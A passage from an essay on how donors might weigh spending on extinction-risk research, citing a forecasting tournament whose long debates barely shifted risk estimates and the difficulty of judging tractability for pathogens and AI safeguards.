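How much a donor should spend on research also depends on how likely the research is to find anything. Dozens of hours of argument in the tournament barely moved people's estimates of the present risk, and the risk several centuries from now is even harder to study. Some aspects of tractability may be easier to learn about. Researchers can test whether a sensor detects a new pathogen or whether a safeguard stops an AI system from misbehaving, but they still have to guess what share of the extinction risk such failures cause. The tournament's organisers hope to find out whether people who do well on questions about 2024 and 2030 also do well on questions about 2050, but donors have to decide long before 2050.
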